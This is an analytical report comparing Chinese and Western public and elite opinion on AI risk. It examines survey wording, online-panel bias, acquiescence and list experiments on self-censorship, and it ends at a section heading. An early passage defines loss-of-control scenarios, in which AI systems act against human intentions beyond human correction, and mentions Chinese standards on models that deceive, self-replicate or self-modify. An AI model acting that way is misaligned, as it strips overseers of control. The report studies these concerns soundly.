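# Public and elite opinion on AI risk in China and the West: why Chinese debate has centred on benefits

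## Background: two debates about AI and the people who take part in them

People in China view artificial intelligence (AI) far more favourably than people in the United States and much of Europe do, and the idea that AI could wipe out humanity has been less prominent in Chinese public discussion. Proposed explanations range from AI's everyday convenience to censorship.

Seedance 2.0 is a video generator from ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok. A New York Times article, which Malaysia's The Star ran as *Where are China's AI doomers?*, compared American and Chinese reactions to it. In the United States, a Seedance clip of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise spread widely, and Hollywood film-makers and writers said their jobs were fast becoming obsolete. In China, the shares of short-video companies surged. Jia Zhangke, one of the country's most famous directors, posted a short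 film made with Seedance in which he discusses film-making with an AI version of himself, and wrote that he was not worried about technology replacing movies. A hashtag about foreign praise for Seedance became a top trend on Chinese social media.

The contrast is only partial. Feng Ji, who founded a leading Chinese video game developer, warned of "unprecedented challenges" to intellectual property law, and some other Chinese creators were also uneasy. Hollywood feared losing work and copyright. None of the people the newspaper quoted on Seedance feared human extinction, so drawing a conclusion from this episode about how the two societies regard that risk requires several more steps and some definitions.

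### Existential risk, loss of control, AGI and superintelligence

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. In the second case, people could live on but never regain power over what happens to them.

Loss of control, in Chinese *shikong* (失控), means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, describes scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need capabilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and an opportunity to do harm, such as access to computing infrastructure. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible result, while others consider such catastrophes implausible,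 either because AI will never acquire the capabilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. An official who warns of *shikong* is therefore not necessarily predicting extinction, which is the most extreme in a range of possible outcomes.

A related Chinese term, "controllable" (可控, *kekong*), is harder to interpret. It has been common in Chinese AI policy for years, and Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, notes that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A Chinese document that calls for controllable AI may therefore have nothing to do with the risk of humans losing control of AI.

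Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that a person can. Even people who accept this definition disagree about how to recognise AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) take a well-educated adult as the standard and give equal weight to ten mental abilities, ranging from reasoning to long-term memory. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks. According to press reports cited in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a financial test, whether the systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans in all aspects of intelligence. Most arguments about extinction concern superintelligence,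 or AGI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent.

### The Western debate of spring 2023

These ideas were old among specialists, but they reached a mass audience in the West in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), commonly known as the pause letter, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a public, verifiable halt that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter warned of propaganda, the automation of fulfilling jobs, nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and loss of control of civilisation.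 It did not ask for a halt to AI development in general, and it does not use the word "extinction". More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) covered the letter, among them Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the count later passed 31,000. The institute offered translations into French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, but not Chinese.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction brought that risk to the front of the debate, and in November the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety. But as Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) points out, discrimination, privacy and jobs dominated much of the Western discussion of AI risk in the same period.

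### *Anquan*: one word for safety and security

Western writers usually discuss these dangers under the name "AI safety". The Chinese term uses *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. English speakers use "safety" for things that may fail by themselves, such as aircraft or reactors, and "security" when they fear an attack. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) uses this distinction to criticise the British government, which renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Observers could argue about what the change implied, but in Chinese both names would ordinarily contain *anquan*.

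*Anquan* also has a political sense. Decoding China, a dictionary of Chinese political terms, quotes Article 2 of the 2015 National Security Law, which defines state security as the relative absence of threats to the state's power to govern, its sovereignty, unity and territorial integrity, the people's welfare and economic development. The same law places the state under the leadership of the Communist Party. *Anquan* can therefore apply to anything from a robot arm that strikes a worker to an article that weakens the Party.

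A single Chinese document on AI safety can cover extreme risks, copyright and political content. In 2024 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued requirements for generative AI. Companies must treat with caution any model able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, concerns familiar to safety researchers in London or San Francisco. They must also suspend a user who enters "illegal" or "unhealthy" content three times in a row or five times in a day. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes both rules and calls the document "security requirements". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also translated the document and counted more than 30 "safety risks" in it, including algorithmic bias and copyright infringement, alongside guidelines on answering questions about China's political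 system.

As a result, outsiders have drawn opposite conclusions from the same Chinese text. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on *anquan*, which the English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace saw the pledge as evidence of "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and Western developers on safeguards against catastrophic risk. Alex Colville of the China Media Project (2025) thought this consensus was largely imagined. He pointed to a standard that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released in March 2025 with input from ten of the 17 signatories. It covers 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions to check their models' answers.

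Colville makes a good case that political control comes first in what the regulator enforces. His evidence shows less about what the companies' engineers worry about, since a firm can test a model for both forbidden opinions and dangerous autonomy. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Sixth Tone that policy documents sometimes leave it unclear which meaning applies, but that security rules can also become building blocks for safety. He gave the example of China's registry of algorithms, which officials might one day use to regulate AGI. Anyone comparing Chinese and English statements has to go by the hazards they list, because the word itself is ambiguous.

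### Who speaks for "China"

Claims about what "China" thinks of AI often fail to distinguish between the general public, scientists, companies and the Party-state (the Communist Party and the government it directs). These groups have different interests and differ at least as much in what they can safely say.

Outsiders learn what the Chinese public thinks mainly from surveys and social media. Some complaints about AI do appear online. A feminist group, for instance, drew attention to openly circulating tutorials for sexually explicit deepfakes, although its attempts to report the images failed. But censors have removed other complaints, including widely noticed posts about crashes of self-driving cars, according to The Star. In late September 2025 the internet regulator began a two-month campaign against material that incites "excessively pessimistic sentiment", as The New York Times' *Cheer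 up, or else. China cracks down on the haters and cynics* reported. The campaign was not about AI in particular, but gloomy posts about AI and jobs could easily fall under it. China also does not permit independent labour unions, which in the West have been among the loudest critics of AI. Chinese workers who fear being replaced therefore have fewer ways to voice that fear, and a lack of complaints on social media is poor evidence that they are not worried.

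Scientists can speak more freely, at least when they warn about risks to humanity in general. According to The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zhang Yaqin, who directs an AI institute there, signed an international statement in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it can be safe. Less famous researchers face everyday obstacles. Fu Jie, who works on making the internal decisions of AI models understandable, told Sixth Tone in early 2024 that safety took up less than 30 per cent of his research time, partly because of a lack of funding, and that the work would not necessarily benefit his career.

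Such scientists' public statements influence policy but are not themselves policy. The blog post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* makes this point about intellectuals generally. The statements also don't show how common these views are. Wasil and Durgin found an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars who had spoken of existential risk, but they had searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and had no access to private discussions. Their collection is evidence only that some senior Chinese academics hold this concern.

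Chinese companies are the most reticent. By contrast, Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, spoke to a Senate committee in 2023 about concerns that a sufficiently powerful AI without safeguards could threaten humanity as a whole. Chinese firms do real safety work but discuss it little in public, writes Lee (2026) in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly tests its models for the most serious risks but does not share the results. Lee argues that this is because the most immediate danger to a Chinese developer is a regulatory violation, especially over politically sensitive content, which could jeopardise its business. Every developer must file its model with the internet regulator before it can legally launch. Ding adds a commercial motive that is hardly unique to China: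 people in industry worry that discussing safety will reveal how capable their systems are.

The Party-state has the widest choice of outlets: leaders' speeches, technical standards, state media and signed essays. In one such essay, from September 2026, the minister of state security put political security ahead of other AI risks. The Party-state also contains several institutions with different jobs. Lee places the Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator on the side of control, and the planning and industry ministries, which are supposed to spread AI through the economy, on the side of speed, but concedes that the camps overlap in practice. Because officials choose their words carefully and many discussions are closed, specialists infer a great deal from small changes in wording. When Xi Jinping used the word *shikong* (loss of control) about AI in a public speech in July 2026,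 Arcesati called it his first known mention of that danger in connection with AI specifically, but doubted that he meant what Western safety researchers mean.

The groups overlap. Zhang Yaqin was president of the technology company Baidu before he moved to Tsinghua, and firms help to write the standards they must follow. But a Tsinghua professor's signature, an optimistic answer to a pollster and an article in state media are different kinds of evidence and cannot replace one another.

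### Three differences that are easy to confuse

In the best-known finding, from a KPMG survey, 69 per cent of people in China said that the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. Nobody knows which benefits and risks the respondents had in mind. A person in Shanghai, for example, may have been weighing shorter hospital queues against telephone fraud.

Someone can expect AI to do a great deal of good and still think it has a small chance of killing everyone. The pause letter itself states that "humanity can enjoy a flourishing future with AI". Someone else may loathe AI for what it does to illustrators and regard talk of extinction as science fiction. Researchers therefore can't infer people's views on extinction from a high survey score for benefits, and need to ask about extinction directly.

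Public debate is different again, because it depends on who has a platform, what editors think is news and what censors allow. Lee argues that Americans debate safety against speed, while the main tension in China is between speed and the Party's control over information, data and social order. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), published in The Straits Times, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke similarly writes that the nightmare in Beijing is that people will use AI to tear society apart. Chinese media also report warnings that AI itself could destroy humanity. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translated a report from the state-run newspaper Global Times about three Anthropic researchers who warned that this could happen within the decade. The headline attributed the warning to a "U.S. researcher", which illustrates how a subject can be well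 known in a country and still be treated there as a foreign debate.

A proposed cause may explain one difference between China and the West but not another. Driverless taxis now run in more than a dozen Chinese cities and may well make people like AI, but people cannot learn from riding in one whether a superintelligence would obey its makers. Censorship can keep a topic out of the newspapers without changing anyone's mind about it. Scientists who privately expect catastrophe cannot add that view to the public debate until they have somewhere to express it.

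## How large the gap in attitudes is and how well it is measured

When pollsters ask people in China and the United States the same question about AI, the share of favourable answers is 34 to 55 percentage points higher in China, depending on the question. The smallest gap comes from a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which asked people to weigh the benefits of AI against its risks. Its often-quoted figures are 69 per cent favourable in China and 35 per cent in the United States. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the survey covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, an average of about 1,000 per country. They answered between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. KPMG's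 version of the announcement adds that Chinese respondents had some of the highest scores on trust, acceptance, excitement and optimism.

China's state news agency, Xinhua, was still citing the 69 per cent figure in September 2026. Its short video *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) attributed the figure to "a recent survey", which it did not name. If this was the KPMG study, as seems likely from the matching figure, the respondents had answered at least 19 months earlier.

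### What the polls asked and found

Ipsos, a French polling company, has the longest series, an annual survey published since 2022. Respondents agree or disagree with a set of statements, including "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". In 2022, 78 per cent of Chinese respondents agreed with that statement, the highest share of any country surveyed, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. In 2024 the shares were 83 and 39 per cent.

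Many newspapers take such figures from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly collection of AI statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The Index's chapter on public opinion compiles other organisations' polls. Writers often cite 84 per cent for China and 38 per cent for the United States, which are the shares who agreed, in the Ipsos survey of March and April 2025, that AI products and services "make me excited". Ipsos asked separately whether the benefits are larger than the drawbacks. On that question Stanford HAI gives a rise of nine points in China between 2022 and 2025, which would bring the Chinese share to about 87 per cent. According to a footnote, Ipsos supplied the Chinese data for 2025 but may not have included them in its own published reports.

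In the early 2025 Trust Barometer from the public relations firm Edelman, 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32 per cent in the United States. In a smaller Edelman poll of five countries, published in November 2025, the share was 87 per cent in China, 67 in Brazil, 39 in Germany, 36 in Britain and again 32 in the United States.

| Survey | People answered or poll appeared | Question | China | US | Gap in points |
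|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | published 2022 | more benefits than drawbacks | 78% | 35% | 43 |
| Ipsos | published 2024 | more benefits than drawbacks | 83% | 39% | 44 |
| Gillespie and colleagues (KPMG) | November 2024 to January 2025 | benefits outweigh risks | 69% | 35% | 34 |
| Edelman | published early 2025 | trust in AI | 72% | 32% | 40 |
| Ipsos | March to April 2025 | AI products make me excited | 84% | 38% | 46 |
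| Edelman | published November 2025 | trust in AI | 87% | 32% | 55 |

The American figures hardly vary, while the Chinese ones range from 69 to 87 per cent. Some of that variation may reflect a real change in opinion. DeepSeek became world-famous in January 2025, between Edelman's two polls, and national pride could have lifted trust. But 15 points is a large rise for one year, and two polls with different samples and questionnaires can differ that much even if opinion hasn't changed. It is safer to say that a large majority of Chinese respondents answer favourably than to rely on any one of these figures.

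A favourable answer can also be lukewarm. In Edelman's November poll, 54 per cent of Chinese respondents said they embraced the growing use of AI, compared with 17 per cent of Americans. At least a third of the Chinese sample must therefore have trusted AI without embracing its growing use.

### The same Americans, with 9 or 38 per cent in favour

The effect of wording is easiest to see in the United States, where several good pollsters ask about AI. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026), a polling organisation, asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Nine per cent were more excited than concerned, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, and 37 per cent chose a third answer, equally concerned and excited. These shares had barely changed from a year earlier, when they were 10, 50 and 38 per cent.

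Within a few months of each other in 2025, Ipsos found that 38 per cent of Americans were excited about AI and Pew found that about 10 per cent were. This 28-point difference within one country is almost as large as the gap between China and the United States in the KPMG study. The two polls asked different questions. Anyone who was a little excited could agree with the Ipsos statement, even if they were also worried, whereas Pew's respondents had to be *more* excited than concerned and could choose a middle answer instead. Comparing the Chinese figure from Ipsos with the American one from Pew would give a misleading gap of about 74 points.

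Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys for the website Our World in Data. In every survey, more Americans had a negative view of AI than a positive one. The shares varied with the wording, and the positive share was lower wherever people could choose a middle answer.

Forced-choice questions also hide mixed feelings, because they count someone who is mostly hopeful the same as an enthusiast. When Gallup, another American pollster, tested a question on whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried about the future, participants objected to having to choose. One person in India was "70% hopeful and 30% worried".

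### Large surveys that left China out

Several of the best-known recent surveys did not include people in China. For example, in June 2026 the London consultancy Public First published a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Indonesia and Vietnam but not China (GZERO Media, 2026). Just over a third of the respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years.

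The poll was nonetheless reported as news about China, because Public First asked people in other countries what they think of Chinese AI. Respondents in 11 of the 15 countries saw China as the leader in AI, but they trusted its models less, according to *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) in the South China Morning Post. Public First subtracted those who distrusted a country's AI from those who trusted it, which gave +22 for Japan, +16 for the United States and −8 for China. These results don't show how people in China feel about AI.

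Pew's 2026 survey is the largest recent survey to use careful national samples. Pew interviewed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June, according to *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026). China was very probably not among those countries. Pew last polled there in 2016 and left China out of its 25-country survey on AI in 2025. Its 2026 report, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), presents China as a power whose regulation of AI people elsewhere were asked to judge.

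Such absences have a practical cause. Chinese rules from 2004 require foreign organisations to work through licensed Chinese survey firms and to obtain official approval for social surveys. It is easier for a company to survey consumer preferences than for an institute to survey opinions of the government. Questions about AI fall somewhere in between, and the Ipsos data show some sign of this. Stanford HAI's charts from the 2025 survey include China on excitement and on jobs, but not on whether people trust their own government to regulate AI.

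### China and its neighbours

Comparing China only with the United States is a poor way to judge whether Chinese opinion is unusual, because Americans are themselves near one end of the range. The 2022 Ipsos survey covered 28 countries, so it allows a wider comparison.

| Country | Agreed in 2022 that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|
| China | 78% |
| Saudi Arabia | 76% |
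| India | 71% |
| Malaysia | 65% |
| South Korea | 62% |
| Spain | 53% |
| Poland | 48% |
| Japan | 42% |
| Great Britain | 38% |
| Germany | 37% |
| United States | 35% |
| France | 31% |

China ranked first, but only narrowly, and the shares fell gradually from country to country with no obvious gap between China and the rest. In 2024 the Chinese share was 83 per cent, followed by 80 per cent in Indonesia and 77 per cent in Thailand. The United States was 44 points behind China. Stanford HAI again puts China and Indonesia together at the top for excitement in 2025.

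National income accounts for part of this pattern. One chapter of Pew's 2026 report is titled "Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries", and Southern (2026) reports in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that people in high-income countries were also more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect job losses. China is a middle-income country, so we would expect optimistic answers there based on income alone.

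But rich Asian countries do not fit the pattern of wealthier publics being less enthusiastic about AI. Singapore is wealthier than almost any country in Europe, yet over 80 per cent of Singaporeans told Ipsos in 2025 that AI would profoundly change their lives within three to five years. In Singapore, as in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, more people were excited about AI products than nervous about them. The Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* describes an older survey, in which majorities in most of the Asian publics it covered considered AI a good thing for society. The shares were 72 per cent in Singapore, 69 in South Korea and 65 in Japan, against 47 in the United States and 37 in France. The interviews took place in 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT, so the difference between Asia and the West is older than the current boom.

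Hong Kong is a special case because it is Chinese by population and sovereignty but has a separate media and legal system. In YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets*, optimism about AI's future impact was highest in Hong Kong, at 33 per cent, compared with 16 per cent overall. A third is low compared with the shares Ipsos and Edelman report, which again shows that these levels depend on the question, but the ranking is similar.

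Attitudes also vary within the West. In the table above, Spain is 22 points more favourable than France. Between 2022 and 2025, agreement that the benefits of AI exceed the drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain. The English-speaking countries are the most consistently pessimistic. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which draws on the 2026 wave in 32 countries, reports that the United States, Canada, Australia and Great Britain are more nervous and less excited than other countries. Asked about AI's effect on society today, 35 per cent of Americans called it negative and 10 per cent positive, and most of the rest saw a mixture. Americans were also the most likely to think that AI would make their country's economy worse.

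Gallup surveyed adults in 37 countries and found that more expressed positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Diego-Rosell (2026), writing for Gallup in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, adds that Western countries showed high levels of worry. By contrast, the Pew Research Center's 2025 report, *How People Around the World View AI*, found more people concerned than excited across 25 countries. The two pollsters covered different countries and asked different questions, so neither result refutes the other.

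A cause that exists only in China, such as the Communist Party's control of the media, cannot explain why Indonesians are nearly as enthusiastic about AI. It could still contribute to Chinese optimism, because two countries can have similar attitudes for different reasons. Without state promotion, Chinese opinion might resemble South Korea's. But an explanation that works for several Asian and middle-income countries has an advantage over one that works only for China.

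### Who answers an online panel

All the Chinese figures above come from online panels, groups of people who have signed up to answer internet surveys, usually for small rewards. Pollsters can make a panel resemble the population of a rich country fairly well, but in poorer countries panel members tend to be younger, better educated and more urban than the population as a whole. Ipsos warns that its samples in China, India, Indonesia and several other countries represent the more "connected" part of the population. The KPMG study has the same weakness. Stanford HAI notes that the study's Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated, and cautions that this may exaggerate how much contact Nigerian workers have with AI.

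By contrast, the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey used national samples and combined telephone, face-to-face and online interviews. This method is better and can reach farmers in India, but Pew does not poll in China. The firms that do poll there mostly hear from people with a smartphone and time to answer surveys.

The bias probably makes Chinese opinion look more favourable to AI than it is, since educated city-dwellers encounter more of AI's conveniences. But it would have to be implausibly strong to explain the whole gap with the United States. Suppose the KPMG panel represents only half of Chinese adults, and 69 per cent of that half are optimists, or 34.5 per cent of all adults. The national figure would then match the American 35 per cent only if about 1 per cent of the other half were optimists. If the other half were instead exactly as sceptical as Americans, the national figure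 would be 52 per cent, still 17 points above the United States.

Gillespie and colleagues also checked whether the composition of the samples could explain the differences between countries. The differences remained after they controlled for age and education, but this check covers only the characteristics they measured. For example, a 60-year-old with little schooling who has joined an online panel may be unusually fond of technology for someone of that age and education.

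### Translation and the habit of agreeing

A question's meaning can change in translation. "Excited" is a cheerful word in English advertising, but a Chinese translator has to choose among words closer to "agitated", "stimulated" or "looking forward to". "Benefits outweigh drawbacks" has a stock Chinese equivalent, 利大于弊 (*li da yu bi*), which pupils know from school essays and some people may read as little more than "good on the whole". The term "artificial intelligence" is also vague. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, a summary of the KPMG study, reports that about half of all respondents say they do not feel they understand AI or when and how it is used.

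No one has measured how much such translation choices shift the Chinese figures, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. A bad translation affects only one question, and three firms have asked about benefits, excitement and trust in different words. The Chinese answers were much more favourable each time. For translation to explain all of these results, the translators would all have had to err in the same direction.

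The tendency to agree is a more serious problem for Ipsos. Some people agree with almost any survey statement, out of politeness or to avoid the effort of thinking, and researchers have found this habit to be stronger in some countries than in others. If it were strong in China, many Chinese respondents would agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks whatever they thought.

The same survey can be used to test whether a national habit of agreeing with statements explains the result, because Ipsos also asked people whether they agreed that AI products "make me nervous". Such a habit should push up both the excited and the nervous answers. In 2025, 84 per cent of Chinese respondents were excited, but fewer than 50 per cent were nervous, compared with 52 per cent globally. Most Chinese respondents were evidently telling the two statements apart. A habit of agreeing may still have added a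 few points to the 84 per cent, but it cannot explain why fewer Chinese respondents than average said AI products made them nervous.

Edelman's trust polls also ask about many things besides AI, and China ranks at or near the top on most of them. In the 2025 Trust Barometer, average trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations was 77 per cent in China and 47 per cent in the United States, a gap of 30 points. The gap for trust in AI that year was 40 points. Much of the apparent confidence in AI may therefore be a general readiness to express trust in surveys, whether respondents feel that trust or have only learned to express it.

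### Would people in China hide their doubts?

Preference falsification means giving a survey the answer that seems safe or expected instead of one's real view. It is an obvious concern in China, where mobile phone numbers are registered to real names, panel members cannot know who will see their answers, and the government has made AI a national priority. A person with doubts about AI might tick "benefits outweigh risks" because it seems the sensible answer.

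Researchers study such concealment with list experiments, which estimate how many people hold a sensitive view without any respondent revealing their own view. For example, a researcher with 2,000 respondents might want to know how many people privately believe that AI does more harm than good.

1. The researcher divides them at random into two groups of 1,000.
2. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a car" and "I like spicy food". Each person reports only *how many* are true, never which ones.
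3. The second group sees the same four statements and a fifth: "AI does more harm than good". These people also report only a number.
4. The researcher compares the averages. Because chance alone decided who went into which group, the four harmless statements should be true equally often in both, and any difference comes from the fifth. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30 per cent hold the sensitive view.
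5. A separate group answers the sensitive question directly. If only 12 per cent admit to the view there, the researcher concludes that about 18 per cent of people hold it but conceal it.

A person who answers "three" does not reveal which three statements apply to them. Someone to whom all five apply loses this protection, because answering "five" shows that every statement is true of them, so researchers choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

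This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If the numbers people report typically differ from the average by about one, the estimate from these 2,000 respondents has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points, compared with about three for a direct question to 1,000 people.

Careless respondents introduce a further error. People who pick a number at random average 2 on a list of four items and 2.5 on a list of five, and the difference of 0.5 makes them look like a group in which half hold the view in question. If the true share is 90 per cent and one respondent in five is careless, the experiment will give an estimate of 82 per cent, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the other eight per cent had been lying.

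In China, scholars have mainly used list experiments to study support for the regime. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, ran four in an online survey. Support was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points lower than when they asked directly, which they considered much more self-censorship than earlier research had suggested. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, measured approval of the Communist Party at over 90 per cent with direct questions and 50 to 70 per cent with lists. They regard the list figures as an upper bound, because some people may not trust the lists either.

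These are large effects by international standards. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, pooled three decades of list experiments on subjects from vote buying to prejudice and found that misreporting typically distorted results by less than ten percentage points.

For concealment to explain the whole AI gap in the KPMG study, the Chinese figure would have to fall from 69 to 35 per cent, which means that about half of the Chinese respondents who gave the optimistic answer would have to be pessimists or undecided people hiding their views. The share would be higher in the other surveys, at 55 per cent of those who said they were excited in the Ipsos poll, where the figure would have to fall from 84 to 38 per cent, and 63 per cent of those who expressed trust in Edelman's poll of November 2025.

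If people conceal doubts about AI exactly as they conceal doubts about the Party, the measured effects can be used to adjust the 69 per cent. Subtracting the ten points typical of the international studies would leave 59 per cent. Subtracting the roughly 25 points found by Robinson and Tannenberg would leave 44 per cent, nine points above the United States. Carter and colleagues' estimates are better applied as proportions, because approval of the Party started from a much higher level. In their milder estimate, support falls from about 90 to 70 per cent, and the same proportional cut would reduce 69 to 54. In their most severe estimate, it falls from 90 to 50, which would reduce 69 to 38.

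The harshest estimate of how much fear inflates Chinese answers would nearly eliminate the KPMG gap, so the objection is a serious one. But it assumes that a question about AI is as dangerous to answer as a question about the Party, and there are good reasons to doubt this. Telling a pollster that the Party governs badly is political opposition, whereas officials and state newspapers themselves discuss AI's risks, including fraud, fake videos and lost jobs. Indonesians and Indians also give highly favourable answers, although they can criticise their governments' technology policy at much lower risk, so if fear produced the Chinese optimism, its close resemblance to theirs would be a coincidence.

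However, the subject may have become more sensitive. In August 2025 the government issued its AI Plus plan to spread AI through most of the economy and society by 2030, and the following month the internet regulator began a campaign against pessimism. Neither can have influenced the 69 per cent in the KPMG study, whose respondents had finished about seven months before the plan was issued. But both could affect later polls, including the one in which Edelman's figure for trust rose sharply to 87 per cent. Even people who aren't afraid may also shade their answers out of patriotism when they suspect that a foreign organisation is comparing China with America.

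A list experiment on AI would be a better guide than these borrowed numbers, and it would not need a very large sample. With 2,000 respondents and a margin of error of nine points, it could easily distinguish a true share of Chinese optimists of 69 per cent from one of 35 per cent, though not from one of 64 per cent.

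## What Chinese respondents say about extinction and a pause

Researchers have rarely asked people in China whether AI could destroy humanity. Three published surveys covered that danger or a pause in AI development, and their results seem to conflict. In 2021, 68 per cent of one group said that very advanced AI poses a risk to human existence, but in 2024 only 17 per cent of another group agreed that AI could threaten the human race. None of the surveys used a random sample of the population. The respondents were students, scientists and people whom an AI institute reached online, so the percentages do not represent the Chinese public.

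### Strong AI in 2021: a danger worth building

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* reports a survey of 1,032 people about "strong AI", a term it uses for both AGI and superintelligence. Yi Zeng, who studies AI and its ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, ran the survey with Kang Sun, who works at a Beijing centre that Zeng founded. They put the questionnaire online from May to July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and shared it on WeChat, China's main messaging app. Participants were anonymous and could skip questions. About 29 per cent were AI researchers or developers, 27 per cent worked in other natural sciences, 5 per cent were scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and 38 per cent had other occupations.

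Of all respondents, 68.41 per cent said strong AI poses a risk to human existence, and 77.13 per cent said it should be developed. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45 per cent must have held both views, because the two shares add up to about 146 per cent.

That combination is understandable because the question did not specify how large the risk had to be, so someone who put it at one in a thousand could say yes. About 69 per cent also thought that strong AI could coexist harmoniously with humans. When Zeng and Sun asked people to describe the benefits and risks in their own words, 73 per cent named benefits, most often higher productivity. The most common worry was that humans would be unable to control strong AI. Many respondents also mentioned unemployment and inequality, and some wrote of machines enslaving or ruling people. Loss of control was a familiar idea to these respondents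 two years before the Western debate of spring 2023, although a questionnaire about strong AI is likely to bring it to mind.

People outside AI were more likely to see an existential risk than those who worked in it. Zeng and Sun separately analysed 63 participants with honours from Chinese scientific bodies, such as fellowships of the China Computer Federation. Of these, 72.13 per cent saw an existential risk, slightly more than in the whole sample, though the difference amounts to only about two people. The result still shows that the concern was not confined to laypeople.

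### The pause letter in April 2023

Zeng, Sun and two colleagues surveyed Chinese views of the pause letter for the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023). They had collected 566 anonymous answers by 4 April, six days after the letter appeared. The respondents lived in most of China's provinces. They knew the subject unusually well, as 92 per cent had already heard of "giant AI models" and 85 per cent had used products based on them.

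Respondents split almost evenly between those who supported some form of pause (33.04 per cent), those who opposed one (30.57 per cent) and those who did not believe one would be effective (29.51 per cent). The supporters included 27.39 per cent who backed the letter's proposal and 5.65 per cent who wanted a wider pause on all research into large models.

Respondents who did not back the pause were not necessarily unconcerned about AI. Some may have feared advanced AI as much as any signatory but doubted that the world's laboratories would stop. One respondent wrote that "calling for a pause is just a show". Others thought that China should respond to the dangers while continuing to develop the technology, or that large models were too limited to be dangerous. Supporters of the pause mentioned opaque models, misuse, unemployment, loss of control and threats to human existence.

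Most supporters of the pause must also have been optimistic about large models. Eighty-six per cent of all respondents expected further research and use of these models to be good for society, so the other 14 per cent would have been a minority of the pause's supporters even if all of them had backed it.

People who built large models were the most opposed to a pause, at 45.71 per cent. Respondents from psychology, medicine, the humanities and the social sciences were more favourable to one than those in AI and computer science. Overall, 90.81 per cent of respondents wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework to be mandatory for every large model used in services to society. Large majorities in every camp agreed, including 82.66 per cent of those who opposed a pause. This is good evidence that respondents accepted the principle of regulation. It is weak evidence of how much they would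 give up for it, because the question did not mention any drawback, such as slower progress or a ban on products that fail the requirements, and it is hard to oppose ethics and safety in general.

### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University in 2024

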